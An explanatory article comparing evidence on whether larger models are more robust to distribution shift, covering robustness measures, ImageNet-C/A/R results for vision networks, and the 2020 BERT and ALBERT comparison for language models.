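# Does scaling up models improve out-of-distribution robustness in language as it does in vision?

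## What out-of-distribution robustness is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution robustness is a model's ability to stay accurate on data from a different source than the data it learned from. A network that recognises animals in pictures from one set of automatic wildlife cameras may do much worse on pictures from cameras in another forest, where the angle, light and background differ. By 2020 several studies had found that larger image models lose less accuracy under such changes than smaller ones. But in language, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) reported in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT, two related families of language models, lost no less accuracy than smaller versions. This contrast may be real, in which case something about text, or about how researchers train and test language models, blocks the benefit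 seen with images, or it may arise because the two fields measured different things.

### Training, adaptation and size

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most modern models are trained in two stages. Pretraining uses a large general dataset, and fine-tuning then adjusts the parameters further using labelled examples of one task.

For images, a standard example is ResNet, a family of networks with shortcut connections that carry a signal past a few layers at a time, which keeps very deep versions trainable. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained versions of up to 152 layers on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Other researchers fine-tune such networks, as Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) did in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*,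 using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

The counterpart in text is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained this network on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and training it to restore them. To fine-tune it, they added one output layer and adjusted every parameter on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative.

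Zero-shot use skips the second stage. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a model, CLIP, to match images with their accompanying text. To classify a picture, a user supplies one sentence per class ("A photo of a dog.", "A photo of a cat.") and picks the one that best matches the picture. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original 50-layer ResNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled training examples. To classify a film review as positive or negative with a language model, a user can append "Overall, the film was" to the review and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word.

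Model size means the number of parameters, with the training data held fixed, while scale covers model size, training data and computation together. BERT comes in a Base version with 110 million parameters and a Large version with 340 million. Both were trained on the same text, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. RoBERTa is the same type of model with more pretraining text, so comparing it with BERT Large mostly tests the effect of data. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) varied the two factors separately in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*. They used BERT models of five sizes, from 2 to 24 layers, and RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 2020 claim about BERT and ALBERT concerns size, so comparing successive commercial systems, which usually differ in size, data and computation all at once, cannot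 directly confirm or refute it.

### Distribution shift

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) defines the terms formally. A model learns from examples of a distribution *D*. Its in-distribution (ID) score is its score on unseen examples from *D*, and its out-of-distribution (OOD) score is its score on examples from another distribution *D′*. Distribution shift is the difference between *D* and *D′*. For a fine-tuned model, *D* is by convention the source of the fine-tuning data, even though the model has seen much other data in pretraining. A zero-shot model has no labelled training set for the task, so "in-distribution" refers to the test set that researchers use as the reference, often ImageNet.

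The difference can be slight. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a second ImageNet test set and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14%. Most tests use a more visible change, of one of these kinds:

- **Corrupted input.** Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of damage, among them noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet test images at five levels of severity. Misspellings would be a rough equivalent in text.
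- **Changed style.** ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect photographs only. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, therefore gathered 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. In text, a model may learn from the terse verdicts of professional film critics and then face long reviews by ordinary viewers.
- **Changed place or topic.** The same image study trained classifiers on shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico and tested them on shopfronts in France, where error rates roughly doubled. A text model may learn from reviews of American restaurants and meet reviews of Japanese ones.
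- **A broken spurious correlation.** A spurious correlation is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In two large collections of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, pairs that share most of their words usually carry the label "implies". A model can exploit this and go wrong on "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". HANS, a test set that Liu and colleagues used, contains as many pairs that contradict the shortcut as pairs that fit it, so a model that relies on word overlap alone scores 50%.

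Whether a test set is out-of-distribution depends on the training data as much as on the test. Blurred pictures were out-of-distribution for a model trained only on ImageNet, but they are common on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web-scale data. Using a standard measure of distance between image collections, they found that ImageNet-C was about 40 units from LAION, a large set of web images. Their own test set, which uses deliberately artificial distortions such as mosaics and glitches, was about 70 units away.

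In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish natural shifts, which use unmodified images, from synthetic shifts, which alter existing images. ImageNet-C and adversarial perturbations are both synthetic, but they test different kinds of robustness. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes to make a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over the corruptions it is likely to meet, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst change within a small size limit. The dispute over model size in language does not concern adversarial robustness. The 2020 study of BERT and ALBERT excluded adversarial examples on the ground that they often have little to do with real-world performance.

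### Three measures

The simplest measure is OOD accuracy, $\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)$, the share of examples from *D′* that model *f* labels correctly. It is useful for choosing which model to deploy, but it mixes robustness with general competence, since a model that is better at the task overall will tend to be better on *D′* too.

The second measure is the generalization gap:

$$\text{gap}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f) - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)$$

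Taori and colleagues give an example in which accuracy on shifted data and the drop in accuracy rank two models differently. Under a shift, the first model falls from 80% to 75% and the second from 90% to 76%. The second is still one point more accurate on the shifted data, but they would call the first more robust because it lost 5 points rather than 14. The same subtraction applies to text tasks with other scores, such as correlation with human ratings.

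The gap has a weakness of its own, because the drop to be expected may depend on where a model starts. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed effective robustness. They plotted ID against OOD accuracy for 78 ordinary ImageNet models, which lay close to a single line, and used the line as a baseline $\beta$. For any ID accuracy *x*, $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that an ordinary model would have. Effective robustness is what remains:

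$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

A model on the line has $\rho = 0$, whatever its accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues point out that high effective robustness does not make a model useful, because a weak model can be well above the line and still make more errors on the shifted data than a strong model on the line.

### Why the line needs a special scale

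A straight line fitted to raw accuracies eventually leaves the range from 0 to 1, which accuracy cannot do. Equal gains in accuracy also remove different shares of a model's errors. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them, while going from 94% to 99% removes five sixths. Researchers therefore rescale both axes before fitting the line. The logit of an accuracy $\alpha$, $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The probit, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, is the point with a share $\alpha$ of the area under a standard normal curve to its left. Both map the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, and Miller and colleagues found the trends substantially more precise on either scale than on raw accuracies.

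Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of why a probit scale might work. Suppose that some test images are harder than others, that their difficulty *d* has a bell-shaped (normal) spread around an average of $\mu$, with $\sigma^2$ as its variance, and that a classifier of skill *s* labels an image of difficulty *d* correctly with probability $\Phi(s-d)$. Averaging over the images gives

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

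The probit of accuracy is then a linear function of skill. On a second test set with a different mean and variance, it is a different linear function of the same skill, so the probit accuracies on the two test sets are linearly related.

This account may be overstated. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, a 2020 analysis of the same ImageNet data, found that two joined line segments on the raw accuracy scale fit almost exactly as well as the probit line, and concluded that the probit line's good fit might be a coincidence. Some shifts produce no usable line. Miller and colleagues trained many networks to detect tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another. Networks with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new slides. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that when the data contain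 spurious correlations, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy is curved even on a probit scale. In such cases, $\rho$ depends heavily on the researcher's choice of baseline.

### A worked example

The three measures can give three different verdicts on the same pair of models. Take an invented task on which ordinary models follow the line

$$\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

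so that the odds of a correct answer under the shift are the square root of the ID odds. A small model has 80% ID accuracy, or odds of 4 to 1. The line predicts odds of 2 to 1 under the shift, which is 66.7%. A large model has 90%, or 9 to 1, and the line predicts 3 to 1, which is 75%. Let both models score exactly what the line predicts.

| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap | Effective robustness |
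|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 points | 0 |
| Large model | 90% | 75.0% | 15.0 points | 0 |

The large model is more robust by OOD accuracy, the small model is more robust by the gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, and the two are equally robust by effective robustness.

A different line reverses the second result. If the shift halves the odds of a correct answer, the small model still falls to 66.7%, but the large one falls only to 81.8%, so the large model now has the smaller gap, at 8.2 points. Effective robustness is again zero for both. The gap can therefore widen or narrow with model size, depending on the line's shape, merely because larger models have higher ID accuracy.

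### Corruption error

Work on ImageNet-C has its own pair of measures, both of which count errors, so that lower is better. Some corruptions are harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep network for images. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of model *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error is

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

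The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the mean of this quantity over the 15 corruption types, usually given in percent. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition. The 50-layer ResNet has an mCE of 76.7, so it makes about 77% as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over corruption types.

Relative mCE first subtracts the error on clean images:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

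and then averages over the corruptions in the same way. Each term in the numerator is a generalization gap, since error is one minus accuracy. Relative mCE is thus the gap in AlexNet units, as mCE is OOD error in AlexNet units, and the two can conflict for the reason already seen. Suppose that the shift in the first version of the invented example is a single corruption at a single severity, and that AlexNet's error rises from 40% on clean images to 60% on corrupted ones. The small model's corruption error is 33.3/60, or 56%, and the large model's is 25/60, or 42%. The relative figures are 13.3/20, or 67%, for the small model and 15/20, or 75%, for the large one. Neither measure has a baseline for what a model of a given clean accuracy should lose, so neither can stand in for effective robustness.

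## The evidence that larger image models are more robust

When Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019, they first compared well-known networks, from AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50 (2015), and concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed. The error rate on ordinary ImageNet test images (clean error) fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7. But relative mCE, which tracks the accuracy lost to corruption, rose from 100 to 105. ResNet-50 made fewer errors on corrupted images mostly because it made fewer errors on all images.

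However, those networks differ in design as well as size. VGG-19, an older design without shortcut connections, has 144 million parameters, more than five times as many as ResNet-50, but its mCE (88.9) and relative mCE (122.9) were both worse. A fair test of size has to compare a small and a large version of the same design, trained on the same images.

### Corrupted photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich made similar comparisons using ResNet, DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, and ResNeXt, a ResNet whose blocks split their work into parallel groups. The number in each model's name is its number of layers, and lower values are better in every column.

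| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

For DenseNet and ResNeXt, the larger version lost about 9% less accuracy to corruption than the smaller one and also had a lower clean error. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that extra capacity and redundancy let large networks work more stably on damaged input, but they did not test that explanation. ResNet is a counterexample, since going from 18 to 50 layers cut mCE by 8 points but left relative mCE slightly higher. Design also mattered more than size in these results. VGG-19 with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, had almost the same clean error as DenseNet-121 (25.8%),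 but its relative mCE was 111.1, 18 points higher. That gap is about twice the effect of size within the DenseNet or ResNeXt family.

Later figures for a deeper ResNet change the picture for that family. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, ResNet-152 has an mCE of 69.3, against 76.7 for ResNet-50. The paper gives no relative mCE, but its other figures allow an estimate of the gap in ordinary percentage points. Multiplying a network's corruption error on each corruption by AlexNet's average error on the same corruption recovers the network's own average error:

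$$\bar{E}^f \approx \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \text{CE}^f_c \cdot \bar{E}^{\text{AlexNet}}_c$$

This comes to about 67% for ResNet-18, 61% for ResNet-50 and 55% for ResNet-152. Subtracting clean error leaves a gap of about 37 points for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and about 33 points for ResNet-152.

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained ResNets of 50, 152 and 500 layers in a separate codebase. The mCE was 80.6, 74.0 and 68.5 respectively, so errors on corrupted images were still falling at 500 layers. They report no clean error for these three networks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a narrower gap between clean and corrupted error. Training details also matter, since ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in one codebase and 80.6 in the other. A difference of 4 points between networks from different papers may have nothing to do with their size.

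Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested the opposite idea, that small networks might be more robust because simple models often generalise well. They used CondenseNet, which is small because many of its connections are removed. One version had a clean error of 26.3%, close to that of DenseNet-121, but its mCE was 80.8, compared with 73.4 for DenseNet-121. A version with even fewer connections did worse on both measures, with a clean error of 28.9% and an mCE of 84.6.

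Larger networks also gave more consistent answers across slightly altered versions of an image. For a companion test, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each test image into a sequence of more than 30 frames with small changes in, for example, brightness or tilt. They counted how often a network's answer flipped from one frame to the next, again as a percentage of AlexNet's figure. This flip rate fell from 56.4% with DenseNet-121 to 46.9% with DenseNet-161, from 52.4% with ResNeXt-50 to 43.2% with ResNeXt-101, and from 72.8% with ResNet-18 to 58.0% with ResNet-50. A network can give the same wrong answer for every frame, so these results support the accuracy results but cannot replace them.

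All these corruptions are artificial. To test whether the results carry over to real corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs of 100 ImageNet classes from Flickr. ResNet-50 misclassified 58.7% of them and ResNet-152 misclassified 54.3%. This 4.4-point improvement is twice the improvement on the ordinary ImageNet test set, where error falls from 23.9% to 21.7%.

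Besides the ImageNet-C study, Hendrycks and colleagues cite one paper as evidence that larger models are more robust, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, by Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille (2020). It studies adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, so its results concern adversarial rather than corruption robustness. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 94.0, much worse than the standard version's 76.7. Evidence that size helps under ordinary distribution shift therefore has to come from other studies.

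### Photographs chosen for their difficulty

ImageNet-A consists of undamaged photographs that are hard to classify, whereas ImageNet-C consists of damaged pictures that a network might otherwise classify easily. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Natural Adversarial Examples* how they built ImageNet-A. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each picture and discarded the picture if either classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, could appear, and picked clear images of a single object by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the classifier step, 1,452 remained after the limit on confusions,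 and 80 were selected.

The finished set has 7,500 images. People classify about 90% of them correctly, by the researchers' estimate, and ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes. On ImageNet-A, accuracy collapses, but it collapses less for larger networks:

| Family | Accuracy on ImageNet-A, from smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| ResNet (18, 34, 50, 101, 152 layers) | 1.2%, 1.9%, 2.2%, 4.7%, 6.1% |
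| ResNeXt (50 layers, 101 layers, a wider 101-layer version) | 4.8%, 5.9%, 10.2% |
| Res2Net (50, 101, 152 layers) | 14.6%, 21.8%, 22.4% |
| DeiT (tiny, small, base) | 7.3%, 19.1%, 28.2% |

Res2Net is a ResNet with redesigned blocks. DeiT is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them with the type of network that BERT uses for words.

The ResNet row is harder to interpret because of how Hendrycks and colleagues selected the images. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), point out that ImageNet-A has a strong selection bias, because its images were chosen based on the errors of particular models. The images were chosen to defeat ResNet-50, so it was bound to score close to zero, and part of ResNet-152's advantage may come simply from being a different network. Scores this low are also weak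 evidence of how the weakest networks rank. AlexNet, for example, got 1.8%, more than ResNet-18.

The DeiT row is better evidence because no DeiT model was used to filter the pictures. DeiT-base beat DeiT-tiny by 21 points. If both models score around 90% or more on normal pictures of these classes, the larger one can be at most about 10 points better on those, so at least half of the 21 points must come from a smaller gap between its accuracy on normal and filtered pictures. As with ImageNet-C, size was one of several influences. For example, Res2Net-50 scored more than twice as high as the much deeper ResNet-152.

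### Renditions and clothes

ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, allows a more exact comparison because Hendrycks and colleagues also report each network's error on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

| Network | Parameters | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 points |
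| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 7.1% | 60.7% | 53.6 points |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 points |
| ResNeXt-50 | 25 million | 7.1% | 62.3% | 55.2 points |
| ResNeXt-101 | 88 million | 6.2% | 57.5% | 51.3 points |

In both families, larger models have a smaller gap between their error on renditions and their error on photographs. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, error fell by 5.2 points on renditions but only 1.1 on photographs, so the gap narrowed by 4.1 points. This improvement is modest. More than doubling the number of parameters removed about 7% of the gap, and ResNet-152 still misclassified more than half of the renditions.

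Changing the training images narrowed the gap more than enlarging the network did. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images distorted with AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix combines simple edits at random, and DeepAugment passes images through a deliberately perturbed image-processing network. This training shrank the gap to 45.2 points without adding parameters. A ResNeXt-101 trained the same way had a gap of 41.8 points, so the larger network still had an advantage.

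The adversarially trained ResNet-50's error rate was 43.5 points higher on ImageNet-R's renditions than on ordinary photographs, a smaller gap than that of any network in the table. But the gap was small because the network misclassified 25.1% of the ordinary photographs, and it also did worse than the standard ResNet-50 on the renditions. The larger ResNets and ResNeXts improved on both sets of pictures.

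In the same paper, size brought no such benefit on DeepFashion Remixed, a set of clothing photographs. The training pictures show garments at medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back and without zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these conditions. Because one picture can contain several garments, the score is mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the correct labels above the incorrect ones.

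ResNet-50 scored 77.6 in-distribution and averaged 55.1 across the eight out-of-distribution test sets, while ResNet-152 scored 80.0 and 57.1. The larger model gained 2.4 points in-distribution and 2.0 points out-of-distribution, so the gap grew slightly, from 22.5 to 22.9 points. The out-of-distribution gain was also uneven. ResNet-152 gained 7.2 points on pictures of clothes that nobody was wearing, but an average of 1.2 points on the other seven test sets, half its in-distribution gain. On garments that appear small in the picture, it gained only 0.6 points.

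Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and real blur, but not on DeepFashion Remixed. They did not test whether larger models handle a change of country better in their shopfront pictures. They could keep each version of those pictures for only 30 days, so they tested only data augmentation methods on them, all with a ResNet-50.

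### Pretrained models of several sizes

Most of the image models discussed so far were trained only on ImageNet, while the language models in the 2020 comparison were pretrained and then fine-tuned. A set of pretrained image models of different sizes is a closer match to those language models.

Djolonga and colleagues varied model size, the amount of pretraining data and the length of training separately. Their small model was a ResNet-50 and their large one a ResNet-101x3, which has more layers and is three times as wide. They pretrained both on between 1 million and 13 million images from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They tested the models on several kinds of shifted data, including frames from YouTube videos.

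With the same data and training length, replacing the small model with the large one could cut the number of errors by 5 to 20%. An error rate of 60%, for example, would fall to between 57% and 48%. These percentages alone don't show that the gap between error on shifted data and error on ImageNet narrowed, because that also depends on how far ImageNet error fell. If both errors fall by the same percentage, so does the gap. Djolonga and colleagues report that increasing the size of models and datasets improved accuracy on shifted data disproportionately and accuracy on ImageNet only marginally, which implies that the gap narrowed.

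The benefit of a larger model generally grew with more pretraining pictures and longer training. But when the researchers trained for a long time on only part of ImageNet-21k, the large model could make more errors than the small one, probably because it had overfitted, that is, learned peculiarities of its training pictures that do not hold elsewhere. The gains were smallest on the YouTube frames. Djolonga and colleagues also built an artificial test set, SI-Score, that varies the size, position and rotation of an object. They report that models became less sensitive to all three as models and datasets grew. In DeepFashion Remixed, by contrast, larger models gained almost nothing on small garments, although the two tests differ in task, training data and pictures.

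Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) tested a much wider range of models in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*. They fine-tuned 100 pretrained image models, with between 3 million and about 600 million parameters, on image collections that each span several domains. PACS, for instance, contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven classes. For each collection, they held out one domain as the out-of-distribution test and fine-tuned on the others. They chose settings such as the learning rate using only in-distribution data, so the test domain could not influence the choice.

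On PACS, each doubling in the number of parameters reduced out-of-distribution error by roughly the same amount. Across 100 models, though, larger size often comes with a newer design or more pretraining data. The best model in the study beat a standard ResNet-50 by almost 25 points on OfficeHome, a collection of images of everyday objects, but it was a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so it differed in size, design and pretraining data. The trend with size also did not hold for VGG or for MLP-Mixer, a design that uses neither convolutions nor the attention mechanism of transformers. EfficientNets, whose designers had used an automated search to maximise ImageNet accuracy, did worse on the new domains than expected from their ImageNet accuracy.

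Naganuma and colleagues report accuracy averaged over three fine-tuning runs for a selection of models. The table gives the resulting gap for the smaller and larger member of each of three families, all pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. ConvNeXt is a convolutional design from 2022, and ViT is the original vision transformer. The test domain is in brackets.

| Smaller → larger model | PACS (art) | OfficeHome (art) | DomainNet (clip art) | VLCS (photographs) |
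|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-152 | 13.6 → 7.3 | 28.5 → 24.6 | −4.8 → −4.4 | 11.4 → 10.9 |
| ConvNeXt-small → base | 5.1 → 4.3 | 16.1 → 15.2 | −5.1 → −5.5 | 7.8 → 9.2 |
| ViT-small → base | 9.8 → 8.7 | 26.3 → 21.0 | −3.0 → −4.4 | 8.9 → 7.9 |

On PACS and OfficeHome, the gap narrows in every family. The ResNet result on PACS is especially clear because ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 had the same in-distribution accuracy, 96.5%. On art, ResNet-50 scored 82.8% and ResNet-152 scored 89.2%, so the larger network is more robust whether measured by OOD accuracy, the gap or effective robustness.

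DomainNet is less informative because the shift caused no loss of accuracy that a larger model could reduce. Its gaps are negative because the clip art was easier than the training domains, which include crude line drawings. All three larger models were more accurate on both kinds of data.

All of this evidence comes from models that are small by later standards. The largest model in the study by Naganuma and colleagues has about 630 million parameters, and the largest in the study by Djolonga and colleagues has about 900 million. Some later image encoders have several billion, and the trend seen below 1 billion may not hold for them. ImageNet-C would also be a weak test of those encoders if, as the 2025 LAION-C study argues, web-scale training data already contain most of the corruptions it uses.

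VLCS is the clearest exception in the study by Naganuma and colleagues. It combines four existing collections of photographs, so the shift is from one set of photographs to another rather than from photographs to art. The gap was slightly smaller for ResNet-152 than for ResNet-50 only because ResNet-152 was less accurate in-distribution. On the test photographs, they scored 73.7% and 73.9% respectively, well within the variation between runs. ViT-small and ViT-base both scored 77.7%, and ConvNeXt-base scored 77.9%, 1.7 points below the smaller ConvNeXt. The larger models were no more accurate on the test photographs, although all the models lost between 7 and 12 points under this shift and so had room to improve.

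## The evidence that larger language models are not more robust

The claim that larger language models are not more robust comes from a short passage in the 2020 study of BERT and ALBERT by Hendrycks and colleagues. They mainly wanted to learn whether pretrained Transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, handle distribution shift better than older language models. Model size was one of several factors they examined.

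### Seven datasets and thirteen models

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote no new test examples. They built each shift by splitting an existing dataset according to its metadata, or by pairing two similar datasets from different sources:

- For film reviews, they trained models on SST-2, which contains terse verdicts by professional critics, and tested them on IMDb, which contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. They also did the reverse. The task is to label a review positive or negative.
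- For restaurant reviews from Yelp, with the same two labels, they trained on one of four cuisines (American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese) and tested on the other three.
- For Amazon product reviews, they used five categories of clothing and two of entertainment, with 50,000 reviews in each. The model predicts a rating from one to five stars.
- STS-B contains pairs of sentences with human ratings of how similar they are in meaning. Hendrycks and colleagues paired two sources of news text (Headlines and MSRpar) and two sources of captions (Images and MSRvid). The score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones, multiplied by 100.
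- ReCoRD is a set of automatically generated questions about news articles. They separated the articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and counted the share of answers that matched exactly.
- For MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for the inference task, they trained on transcripts of telephone calls and tested on transcripts of face-to-face conversations and on letters.

The simplest of the thirteen models was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Six others started from word2vec or GloVe, two published collections that represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. They combined these lists using averaging, a convolutional network, or an LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. DocQA, an older reading comprehension model, also used GloVe. The remaining five were pretrained Transformers: BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT.

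The pretrained models usually lost much less performance on the new data than the older ones. When models trained on image captions were tested on video captions, the LSTM with word2vec fell from a score of 75.7 to 38.3, while BERT Base fell from 91.8 to 89.5 and RoBERTa stayed at about 94. When trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, the same kind of LSTM lost 26.3 points and BERT Base lost 4.3. One exception was a convolutional network with GloVe, which lost 3.8 points when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. That was slightly less than BERT Base lost, although the network's accuracy on IMDb was 6.5 points lower than BERT Base's.

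### BERT Base against BERT Large

BERT Large has about three times as many parameters as BERT Base and learned from the same text. The table gives each model's score on its training source and on the test source. The changes are based on unrounded scores, so a few differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown.

| Training source → test source | BERT Base | Change | BERT Large | Change |
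|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 91.9 → 87.5 | −4.4 | 93.6 → 88.3 | −5.3 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 91.8 → 87.6 | −4.3 | 92.9 → 88.6 | −4.3 |
| STS-B: Images → MSRvid | 91.8 → 89.5 | −2.3 | 92.8 → 90.5 | −2.3 |
| STS-B: MSRvid → Images | 92.4 → 85.8 | −6.6 | 93.9 → 86.8 | −7.1 |
| STS-B: Headlines → MSRpar | 87.0 → 69.9 | −17.1 | 88.3 → 63.6 | −24.7 |
| STS-B: MSRpar → Headlines | 78.8 → 73.0 | −5.8 | 81.6 → 71.7 | −9.9 |
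| ReCoRD: CNN → Daily Mail | 53.2 → 46.7 | −6.6 | 67.2 → 59.8 | −7.4 |
| ReCoRD: Daily Mail → CNN | 48.2 → 51.8 | +3.6 | 61.2 → 65.5 | +4.3 |
| MNLI: Telephone → Letters | 81.4 → 82.3 | +0.9 | 84.0 → 85.1 | +1.0 |
| MNLI: Telephone → Face-to-face | 81.4 → 80.8 | −0.7 | 84.0 → 83.2 | −0.8 |

In every row where the shift reduced BERT Base's accuracy, it reduced BERT Large's by at least as much. On Yelp, BERT Base lost an average of 0.8 points across the twelve pairs of cuisines, and BERT Large lost 0.9. Hendrycks and colleagues report only BERT Base for Amazon, so that dataset provides no evidence about the effect of size.

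In most rows, the number of points lost on the shifted data differs by less than one between BERT Large and BERT Base. The two large differences are both in the similarity of news sentences, where BERT Large lost 7.6 and 4.1 points more. BERT Large scored lower than BERT Base on the shifted data in those two rows but higher in the other eight, which matters for the next section's argument about measures.

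In the ReCoRD rows, both models do better on CNN questions whichever articles they were trained on, so the CNN questions seem to be easier. It is fairer to compare scores on the same questions after training on different articles. On Daily Mail questions, BERT Base scored 48.2 after training on the Daily Mail and 46.7 after training on CNN, a loss of 1.5 points. Averaged over both sets of questions, training on the other outlet's articles lowered scores by about 1.5 points for both BERT Base and BERT Large, so size neither helped nor hurt robustness here.

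The study has two weaknesses as evidence about size. Hendrycks and colleagues give one score per model for each pair of sources, with no repeated runs or error bars. So we can't tell whether repeating the fine-tuning would reproduce the 7.6-point difference on news sentences, let alone the differences of a few tenths. The tables also cover only one increase in size. In vision, comparing only ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 would have missed the benefit that ResNet-152 showed on ImageNet-C.

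ALBERT is a variant of BERT that reuses one set of parameters in every layer, so it has few parameters for its depth. Hendrycks and colleagues report that larger ALBERT models did not narrow the gap either. They show this in a chart without a table of scores, so it is hard to judge how consistent the result was.

### Distillation and unfamiliar text

DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT, a method called distillation. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that distillation can reduce robustness, citing results such as those on ReCoRD, where DistilBERT lost 10.2 points going from CNN to Daily Mail articles and BERT Base lost 6.6. But DistilBERT also gained more in the opposite direction (7.2 points against 3.6). On the same questions, DistilBERT scored about 1.5 points lower when trained on the other outlet's articles than when trained on the same outlet's, the same drop as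 the two BERT models.

Results on the other datasets are mixed. On MNLI, DistilBERT lost 1.9 points on letters, where BERT Base gained 0.9, and 1.4 points on face-to-face conversations, where BERT Base lost 0.7. On Yelp, DistilBERT gained about half a point on average under the shift, while BERT Base lost 0.8. The evidence that distillation reduces robustness is therefore weaker than the headline figure suggests. Where DistilBERT does lose more, its smaller size could be part of the reason, which would count against the claim that size makes no difference.

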